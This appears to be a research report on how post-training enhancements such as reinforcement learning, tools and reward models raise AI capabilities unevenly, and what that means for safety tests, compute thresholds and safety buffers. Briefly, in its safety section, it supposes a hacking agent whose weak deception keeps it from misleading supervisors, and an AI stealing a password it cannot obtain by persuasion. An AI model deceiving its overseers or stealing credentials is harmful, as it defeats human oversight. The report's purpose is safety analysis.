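Other researchers combine several kinds of reward or avoid checking answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist-based training, cites an experiment in which checklists and automatic checks worked better together than either did alone. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes teaching models to reason from demonstrations, which requires good examples but no program to check answers.

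### Uncovering ability or creating it

Post-training may mostly uncover abilities a model acquired in pretraining. If so, gains should be large where the base model sometimes succeeds and small where it never does.

The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes this likely. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance of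 at least one success in eight attempts, compared with 8% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

To look for hidden abilities, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

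| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| After training, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more maths, programming and visual reasoning problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem (pass@1). The base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths and science benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had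 not introduced new ways of reasoning.

By contrast, a model trained by distillation on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also sound, and concludes that reinforcement learning does teach correct reasoning. But lucky guesses probably do not explain all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

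More recent experiments mostly confirm that short training runs uncover existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved after training but not before, when tested on its single most likely answer. With 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. Much of the benefit of short training came from learning to format answers correctly, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

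*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of one model before and after reinforcement learning on addition problems. The model's written reasoning changed, but information about which digits to carry was equally easy to read from its internal activity before and after training. When Dalton gave the trained version's reasoning to the earlier versions, their answers became more accurate too.

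Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had learned before reinforcement learning. In each arithmetic problem, the model had to find either the result of a series of operations or the unknown starting number. Reasoning forwards suits the first kind of problem, and reasoning backwards suits the second. One copy of the model learned only to reason forwards, another only backwards, and a third learned both but used one or the other at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems.

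After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the copies with only one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The copy with both exceeded 95% because it learned which method to use for each problem. None of the copies developed a new method. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised one geometry score by almost 70 points, from 13%, but scores stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

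Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can also create ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained tiny models entirely on artificial maths problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of this length. But when they used it on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on longer problems.

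Post-training also depended on the models having seen some relevant examples in pretraining. When the same kind of maths problem appeared in a new setting, post-training had little effect if that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining examples, but 1% was enough for post-training to help.

These results help reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested mostly maths and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so there were fewer new abilities for post-training to create. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more training would change the outcome. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning let models solve problems that their base models could not.

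Cai and colleagues achieved this with outside help. Before each of three rounds of training, they showed the model 20 worked solutions to problems it rarely or never solved. On three maths benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain may come from the worked solutions themselves, since Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model adds ability.

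Researchers have also made forecasts from models' hidden abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks where the models had done no better than guessing. Fine-tuned models started to beat guessing at a smaller scale than models without fine-tuning. In some cases, this let the researchers predict whether models with up to four times the training compute would beat guessing without fine-tuning.

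A CEG based on single attempts does not depend on whether training uncovers ability the base model already has or creates new ability. But the difference matters to anyone who can check answers automatically. If training only uncovers ability, the base model can achieve the same result by making many attempts, which takes more inference compute.

### Gains that spread to other domains

If reinforcement learning taught a general ability to reason, training on maths would improve every other kind of reasoning. Yang and colleagues tested this by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, each on a single domain. The table shows the change in each test score in percentage points.

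| Training data | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

Training of any kind improved maths, but only training on logic puzzles raised the logic score from 21% to 98%. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen plenty of maths but few such puzzles in pretraining, which supports the idea that training on other subjects can bring out abilities a model already has.

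Some of the spread in gains probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. The model began at about 10% on the science test, although guessing among the four options would score 25%, so learning the form must account for part of its gain there.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Maths, programming and science improved with training in other domains, while logic, predicting a program's output and reading tables needed training data from their own domains. The final models, trained on all six domains, solved logic-grid puzzles that their base models could not solve even with many attempts.

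Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after comparing 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the domains of the training data and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Changes outside the training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Eight models got worse even in the domains they were trained on.

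To control for differences between the published models, Hu and colleagues also trained models on maths alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, with a larger model, and found broader benefits:

| Starting model | Maths | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, already trained to reason | +3.1 | −1.8 (programming and knowledge) |
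| 3 billion, already trained as an assistant | +6.5 | +1.4 (programming and knowledge) |
| 14 billion, base model | +26.1 | +7.5 (conversation, common sense, instructions, false claims) |

Much of the difference probably depends on whether the model has already been through post-training. A base model still has to learn how to follow instructions and present an answer, which helps with almost any test, while a post-trained model has less of this left to learn. The gap between the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gains in maths and its results elsewhere also widened as training continued, then levelled off after about one pass through the data.

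Model size is a weaker explanation. When Hu and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of the same models, gains increased more with size inside the training domains than outside them.

The training method matters more. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned their 14-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions to the same maths problems. This raised the maths average from 28% to 50%, almost as much as reinforcement learning did. But it lowered the average on the other tasks in the table from 46% to 21%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 53%. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model itself produces, so it changed the model's behaviour much less than imitating another model's text did, even on tasks unrelated to maths.

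The effect of training in one domain on performance in another also depends on which domains are involved. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained separate copies of a model on maths, science, programming, instruction-following and tool use. Maths training raised the GPQA science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as science training did. But instruction-following training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's tool-use score by 9.8 points.

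The copies' parameters showed the same pattern. Training on maths and on science moved them in slightly similar directions, while training on instruction-following and on tool use moved them in almost unrelated directions. Hu and colleagues likewise found that training on maths or programming improved performance in the other, but not in law, medicine or finance.

### Missing parts

A tool helps with one part of a task, so its effect on the overall score depends on how well the model does the other parts. Suppose a task requires a model to interpret a question and do a calculation, and a calculator raises its success at the calculation from 30% to 95%. If the model interprets 90% of the questions correctly, its overall score rises from 27% to about 86%. If it interprets only 10% correctly, the score rises from 3% to 9.5%. The calculator adds nothing on a task without calculations.

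The uneven effects of tools fit this explanation well. Toolformer's tools improved arithmetic but not translation, and web browsing helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in cybersecurity. A tool should also help less once a model can do without it. For instance, ready-made file tools helped the smallest Nemotron model but not the largest.

However, models may lack the ability to combine skills, which a calculator or search engine can't supply. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training on tasks that combine several of them. Training on single operations was not enough to teach models to combine them.

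Models learn to combine skills better when they train on combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. By reusing solutions to parts of the problem, it learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and with structures it had not seen in training. Real hacking and laboratory projects also combine many skills, so a model that scores well on the separate steps may still fail at the whole project.

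This explanation is less useful for capabilities where nobody can identify the missing part. In persuasion, for example, giving models information about the user seemed promising but helped very little.

### Where developers put their effort

Some capabilities may lag because few people have worked on them. Cheng and colleagues note that most research on reinforcement learning for reasoning trains and tests models only on maths and programming. Companies also have commercial reasons to specialise, as Cursor does in programming.

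If effort is what matters, the first serious attempt at a neglected capability should bring a large gain, and later attempts should bring less. Results from Wu and colleagues roughly fit this pattern. The table compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family before and after extra training in each test's domain. The smaller model is newer and started with much better maths scores.

| Test | Older model, 8 billion parameters | Newer model, 4 billion parameters |
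|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 19% to 39% | 49% to 52% |
| IFBench (following unusual instructions) | 26% to 43% | 30% to 49% |

Maths training added 20 points to the older model and only 3 to the newer one, probably because Alibaba had already trained the newer model more thoroughly in maths. Both models could still improve a lot at following unusual instructions. Because the comparison covers only two models, other differences between them could also explain these results.

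More effort does not always produce large gains, however. The puzzle score in Yang and colleagues' experiment reached only 29% even after training on puzzles, and more practice at security challenges barely improved gpt-oss. The effort explanation also overlaps with the one about how easy tasks are to check, because developers who want quick results will choose tasks that are easy to check. A fair test would give the same budget to several neglected capabilities, some easy to check and some not, and compare the gains.

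### Capabilities that nobody has tried hard to improve

A model's low score on a capability before training is a poor guide to how high it could score afterwards. The 4-billion-parameter model solved about a fifth of the logic problems before training and nearly all of them after training on only 5,000 practice problems. A forecast based on its first score, or on its small improvement after maths training, would have been far too low.

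The base model's results over many attempts are a better guide to how much a capability will gain. If the model sometimes succeeds and a program can recognise the successes, reinforcement learning will probably make them much more common. If it never succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, and developers will need easier practice problems, worked solutions or more relevant pretraining data. But it is hard to establish that a model never succeeds, because one that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, which is enough for training to start from.

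Capabilities that are hard to check may improve more slowly, but a better reward could change that quickly. Checklists have already made medical advice trainable to some extent, and a reward model has done the same for persuasion.

A capability may also improve without anyone working on it, if it resembles maths, science or programming and pretraining covered it well. This could plausibly happen with hacking, which relies heavily on programming, and is less likely with persuasion. These are guesses, because none of the transfer experiments measured hacking, persuasion or laboratory work.

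## Do these gains widen or close the gaps between capabilities?

Since 2024, post-training has mostly widened the gap between tasks that a computer can check, such as maths and coding, and more open-ended work. The gap has grown in test scores, and probably in the length of task that models can complete. Whether it has also grown in training compute is unknown, because the estimates for persuasion are too uncertain to show whether the gap has widened or narrowed. One enhancement can push several capabilities past a dangerous level together, even if it helps some far more than others, so a widening gap does not mean that dangerous capabilities will arrive one by one.

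### Three ways to measure a gap

The gap between two capabilities can be a difference in raw scores, in distance from human experts, or in the training compute that a model still needs to reach some level. An invented example shows how these can disagree:

| | Coding | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 60 | 45 |
| Experts' score | 80 | 50 |
| Points short of experts | 20 | 5 |
| Points gained per tenfold training compute | 20 | 2 |
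| Compute needed to match experts | 10 times as much | 316 times as much |

Coding's raw score is 15 points higher than manipulation's. Relative to experts, manipulation is ahead, because it is only 5 points below their score. Measured in training compute, coding is ahead again, because manipulation improves so slowly with scale.

Now suppose an enhancement adds 10 points to coding and 4 to manipulation. The raw gap widens from 15 points to 21. Manipulation was 15 points closer to expert level than coding, and is now 9 points closer. The compute gap disappears, because the model now needs about three times as much compute to match the experts at either skill. One researcher could correctly report that the enhancement widened the gap, and another that it closed it.

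Raw scores are the weakest of the three measures. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small difference in score may reflect a huge difference in ability or almost none. Comparing scores on two different benchmarks is even harder to justify.

Human experts provide a point of reference. A score of 61% on AISI's biology questions is well above the experts' 38%. But the distance from experts also needs a unit, and equal steps in the obvious units can differ in difficulty. METR, for example, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside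 that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Training compute avoids these problems, but it depends on the returns to scale, which researchers have rarely measured well.

### How an enhancement changes the compute gap

Suppose an unenhanced model needs training compute T to reach a chosen level of some capability. A post-training enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of g makes a model trained with compute C perform like an unenhanced model trained with g × C. The enhanced model reaches the chosen level when g × C = T, so it needs training compute T/g.

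Suppose that capability 1 leads and capability 2 lags, which means that T₂ is larger than T₁. The gap is T₂/T₁ before the enhancement. Afterwards it is

(T₂/g₂) / (T₁/g₁) = (T₂/T₁) × (g₁/g₂)

The gap closes only if the lagging capability has the larger gain. If g₂/g₁ is greater than T₂/T₁, the order reverses. The table gives an example in which coding needs 10^26 FLOP and manipulation needs 3 × 10^26, first with gains of 30 for coding and 3 for manipulation, then with the gains swapped.

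| | Coding needs | Manipulation needs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Coding first, by a factor of 3 |
| Coding gains 30, manipulation 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Coding first, by a factor of 30 |
| Coding gains 3, manipulation 30 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Manipulation first, by a factor of 3.3 |

In the last row, the gap reverses and ends up slightly wider than it was at the start. This happens whenever g₂/g₁ exceeds the square of the original gap. Here g₂/g₁ is 10 and the square is 9.

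The calculation assumes each gain is the same for models of all sizes. If an enhancement helps large models more than small ones, the calculation should use the gain at T/g, the lower amount of compute at which the enhanced model first reaches the level. A gain measured on a larger model would be too high.

The published estimates do not show which row of the table is closest to reality. Reasoning training has a CEG of about 10 on maths and science, while the CEG of the persuasion reward model on commercial models could be 2.5 or 93. If a developer applied both, persuasion might fall behind maths and science by a factor of four or catch up by a factor of nine.

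### What a compute gap means in practice

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a threefold gap corresponds to about eight months of growth and a thirtyfold gap to about two years.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates what such a gap means in human skill. Effective compute counts both computation and better algorithms, converting the latter into the increase in scale that would have had the same effect. The essay's guess is that a developer could turn each tenfold increase into three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled, measured by the spread of skill among people in a profession. In a profession of 2 million people, moving from 1 to 3 standard deviations above the median raises someone's rank from about 300,000th to about 2,700th.

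At that rate, a threefold gap corresponds to about 0.6 standard deviations and a thirtyfold gap to about 1.8. Suppose a model has just reached the level of the 2,700th-best programmer. If its manipulation ability lags by a factor of 3, it would rank about 15,000th among 2 million professional manipulators. If it lags by a factor of 30, it would rank about 220,000th, still better than almost nine in ten of them.

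The essay's main evidence is that GPT-4 scored about 1 standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Scores in competitive programming and on the AIME maths competition also rose by about 1 standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative, and other evidence, such as the training of a Go program, suggests 2 standard deviations or more.

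The rate also varies between skills. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. None of the evidence behind the figure of 1.2 concerns social skills, so it could be far off for manipulation. In the largest persuasion experiment, a tenfold increase in compute moved attitudes by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, and it is unclear how many standard deviations that represents among human persuaders.

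### Several capabilities at once

A model trained with compute C already has every capability whose threshold T is at most C. An enhancement makes it perform like an unenhanced model trained with g × C, where g differs between capabilities. The enhancement therefore adds every capability whose T lies between C and g × C.

In the example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has too little compute for either coding or manipulation. If post-training gains are 3 for coding and 30 for manipulation, it performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in coding and 1.5 × 10^27 in manipulation, so it acquires both capabilities at once. So does any model trained with between 3.3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the gains are instead 30 for coding and 3 for manipulation, no model that lacks both capabilities acquires them together.

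An enhancement can release both capabilities together if it helps the leading one at all and its gain for the lagging one exceeds the original gap, which is 3 here. If both conditions hold, the difference between the two gains doesn't matter.

The jump can be larger when there are more capabilities. Suppose each dangerous capability needs three times as much compute as the one before. Models would then gain about three of them every two years from growth in pretraining compute. An enhancement with a gain of 30 on all of them would add three as soon as developers applied it to an existing model.

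Some safety plans depend on dangerous capabilities appearing one at a time. A developer who discovers that a model can hack might expect to have time to build defences and apply the lessons before the next dangerous capability appears. If three capabilities appear together, the developer has no time to learn from the first and may not have finished the tests for the others. Other plans depend on a model being unable to do something. For example, a company might let a skilled hacking agent work on the company's systems because the agent is too poor at deception to mislead its supervisors. An upgrade that improves both skills could suddenly undermine that argument.

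Many harmful projects also require several skills, so they become possible only when a model has all of them. In the example, an attack that requires both coding and manipulation takes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP without enhancement. Gains of 30 for coding and 3 for manipulation lower this to 10^26 FLOP, and swapping the two gains lowers it to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For such attacks, the gain in the lagging skill matters most. But as Redwood Research points out, an AI system may have many routes to its objective, so a weakness in one domain may not hold it back much. For example, a model that cannot persuade an employee to reveal a password may still be able to steal it.

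### Maths and coding have pulled ahead

Zhang and colleagues tracked how much performance developers could get from a given amount of pretraining compute as post-training methods changed. They used thousands of open models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated an attainable score, which only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. They made these estimates from the models of one period and checked them against models from the next. If post-training had improved in the meantime, more than 2% of the newer models would exceed the attainable score for their pretraining compute.

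On four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), science (GPQA), reasoning about stories and a mixture of other hard tasks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models scored above the line more often on the hardest MATH problems, and a test of following instructions showed a smaller shift. The leaderboard data end in March 2025, but Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026. The main exceptions were again in maths, mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

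The newer methods therefore had a CEG of about 1 relative to the older ones on four benchmarks, and above 1 in maths. This is direct evidence that the gap between capabilities widened at fixed compute, though it doesn't cover any dangerous capabilities.

The result for science seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training had a CEG of about 9 on the hardest GPQA questions. A likely reason is that models write out their answers only on the leaderboard's maths and instruction-following tests. On the other four, the leaderboard compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. The model cannot reason before it answers these tests, so much of the benefit of reasoning training would not appear.

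Among models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Maths went from 12 points behind MMLU-Pro to 42 points ahead. Not all of this is due to post-training, because developers now train small models on much more text. On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score barely changed at fixed compute, so most of the rise there probably came from the extra pretraining.

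Models may also have seen maths test questions during training. To check, Zhang and colleagues looked at whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on it than their scores on another maths test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small advantage that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so leaked questions are unlikely to explain much of the progress in maths.

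Epoch AI adds a similar caution about its finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. The three measures that showed this acceleration mostly cover programming and maths, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Open-ended work

METR's best-known trend, the growing length of tasks that models can complete, originally covered only software engineering and research. METR named this as an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), because AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

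METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains in capabilities relevant to AI research, including on tasks that are hard to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

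In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite their own test, in which agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

METR's account of progress on both checkable and open-ended tasks is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' account of a growing gap between them, because a gap can grow while both sides improve. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months on checkable tasks and every 6 months on open-ended ones. After a year, it would have grown eightfold on checkable tasks and fourfold on open-ended ones, so the ratio between the two horizons would have doubled.

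The rejected papers show only that a gap exists. To show that it is growing, researchers need to repeat the same open-ended test with successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

Some evidence that the gaps are growing comes from AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data on real tasks, including data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as for work inside Google. Naam also finds that the difference grew between June and October 2026. But the benchmark figures are estimates converted from a general index of capabilities. Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate on real tasks.

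Measurement error probably doesn't explain a 33-fold difference. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in human completion times could shift models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the errors ran in opposite directions in two domains, they could create an apparent gap of about fivefold. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so growth rates are a safer guide to whether a gap is widening than horizons at a single date.

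### Neglected skills and general agents

Social capabilities could catch up quickly if developers trained for them. Using a reward model made open models about 2 points more persuasive. Persuasion improves so slowly with pretraining that this was a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 19, meaning that the same improvement would have taken 19 times as much pretraining compute.

But catching up may be expensive, since such a reward model is trained on conversations with real people. A capability can also close a large compute gap with little change in its effects on people.

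General agents may also improve most capabilities together, because planning, correcting mistakes and searching for information are useful in hacking, laboratory work and long conversations. Reasoning training improved performance on about 90% of Epoch AI's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress even on tasks that are hard to score. Both results suggest that the typical gain is above 1 in most domains, although benchmark collections contain few tests of social skills.

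An upgrade can improve capabilities generally while widening coding's lead. If a new agent had a CEG of 30 in coding and 10 in manipulation, the gap in the earlier example would widen from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9. But any model trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would gain both capabilities from the same upgrade.

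## What do uneven gains mean for safety tests and compute thresholds?

A safety test shows the least that a model can do, because better elicitation or a later enhancement could raise the result. If later gains differ between capabilities, a safety margin that is ample for hacking can be far too small for manipulation. Laws in the EU and California count post-training compute, but many enhancements use so little that they hardly change the total. A compute threshold is therefore better for choosing which models to test than for judging how dangerous a model is.

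### Why a test gives a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the skills to do so. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks those skills, because the cause may be a poor scaffold, a small token budget or a refusal. Scores can also be too high, for example when a model has seen the questions in training, but weak elicitation always lowers them.

Small shortcomings in a test's setup can add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine aspects of the setup, such as tools, prompts and reasoning mode. If each imperfect choice preserves 90% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve 0.9^9, or about 39%. The real loss may be smaller, because one aspect can partly make up for another. For example, longer thinking can partly make up for a poor scaffold.

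Evaluators put more effort into some tests than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. METR treats all the results as lower bounds, but the bounds are probably closer to the true values for those two models.

Evaluators also put more effort into eliciting some capabilities than others. AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cyber tasks, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges to see how dangerous it could become. The manipulation tests of Gemini 3 Pro varied only the prompt. They didn't train the model to manipulate or use a reward model to choose its replies, so its score could be much further below its potential than the cyber scores are. But a capability that gets less effort doesn't necessarily have a large elicitation gap. A reward model barely helped commercial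 models persuade people, and extra training barely helped gpt-oss with hacking.

### How far published tests lag behind

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far published evaluations lag behind the best available models. From 112,303 candidate records, they selected 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, and obtained the full text of 4,766. The median paper tested a model 10.85 points behind the best one available at the time, and this gap grew by about 5.5 points a year.

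The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5, released about nine months later, scores 149.9. The median gap is 1.4 times that difference, or roughly a year of progress at the same pace. The gap does not translate directly into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because the index measures performance but not what produced it.

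Slow peer review accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. Cost probably matters too, since a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

These 10.85 points reflect only the choice of model. Weak elicitation would widen the gap, but most papers give too little detail to tell by how much. Only 21% of the full-text papers that tested a model capable of reasoning stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of all the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the model tested.

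The audit has limits. A language model extracted its data from the papers, and a paper's results can be correct even if the model it tested was behind the frontier. The audit also leaves out tests of dangerous capabilities, which AISI and the developers usually run on new models, but the evidence on persuasion comes largely from academic experiments, which face similar delays.

### Safety buffers

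Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches a capability level they consider dangerous. The buffer leaves room for later enhancements. Only a few companies can afford to pretrain a frontier model, but far more people can afford to enhance one, perhaps in ways its developer did not foresee.

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy had a rule of this kind, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic had to retest its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch post-training enhancements. It also had to keep a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. A model just outside the buffer could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still need 1.5 times as much to reach that level.

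In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompts or choosing the best of several answers.

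Six months of post-training enhancements could use up much of a buffer. At the rate Lifland and colleagues estimated, they would have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3, with a range of 2 to 6. But this rate is an average over tasks, so a buffer based on it can be too small for a capability that gains more than average.

Suppose an unenhanced model becomes dangerous in both hacking and manipulation at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. With a fourfold buffer, protective measures start at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it without those measures. Later, someone finds an enhancement with a gain of 3 in hacking and 20 in manipulation.

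| | Hacking | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the later enhancement | 3 | 20 |
| Unenhanced model with equal performance | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dangerous level (10^26 FLOP) | Not reached | Exceeded by a factor of 4 |
| Smallest buffer that always works | 3 | 20 |
| Protective measures would start at | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |

A fourfold buffer is enough for the post-training gains in hacking but much too small for those in manipulation. A twentyfold buffer would cover both, but it would subject many models to measures against hacking that they do not need.

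Testers also have to convert the buffer from compute into points on a test. If multiplying compute by ten adds b points, a k-fold buffer equals b × log10(k) points. On a coding test where b is 20, a fourfold buffer is 12 points. In the largest persuasion experiment, b was 1.83 for open models, so a fourfold buffer is only 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a twentyfold buffer is 2.4 points. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and a standard deviation of 25 in their ratings, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.1 points, the same size as the fourfold buffer. A persuasion test therefore needs a very large sample before testers can apply a buffer to it.

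### A separate buffer for each capability

Each capability could have its own buffer, but the gains are too uncertain to set the widths precisely. For the reward model's effect on commercial models' persuasiveness, the CEG could be 2.5 or 93. If the dangerous level were 10^26 FLOP, protective measures would start at 4 × 10^25 FLOP with a CEG of 2.5, and at about 10^24 FLOP with a CEG of 93. The wider buffer would cover many models that pose little risk.

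A single buffer for every capability doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes equal gains. Developers could instead start with a rough ranking and use wider buffers where they have done less elicitation or where experimental results conflict. They could then do the same amount of elicitation in each domain and narrow a buffer if serious attempts produced only small gains.

A mistake matters more when the company that made the model no longer controls it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards when a new enhancement appears. It cannot do this with an open-weight or stolen model, so the buffer for those models has to cover years of enhancements by other people.

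### What company frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature of many company policies, meaning that the companies intend to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities. The policies differ in how they deal with enhancements that appear after the tests.

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has no numerical buffer. It requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to do an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. A better scaffold for an existing model would not clearly trigger that extra analysis. The test in the 2025 version was whether a model would stay below a threshold unless widely accessible enhancements advanced surprisingly fast. An enhancement that greatly improves one neglected capability would be a surprisingly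 fast advance of this kind.

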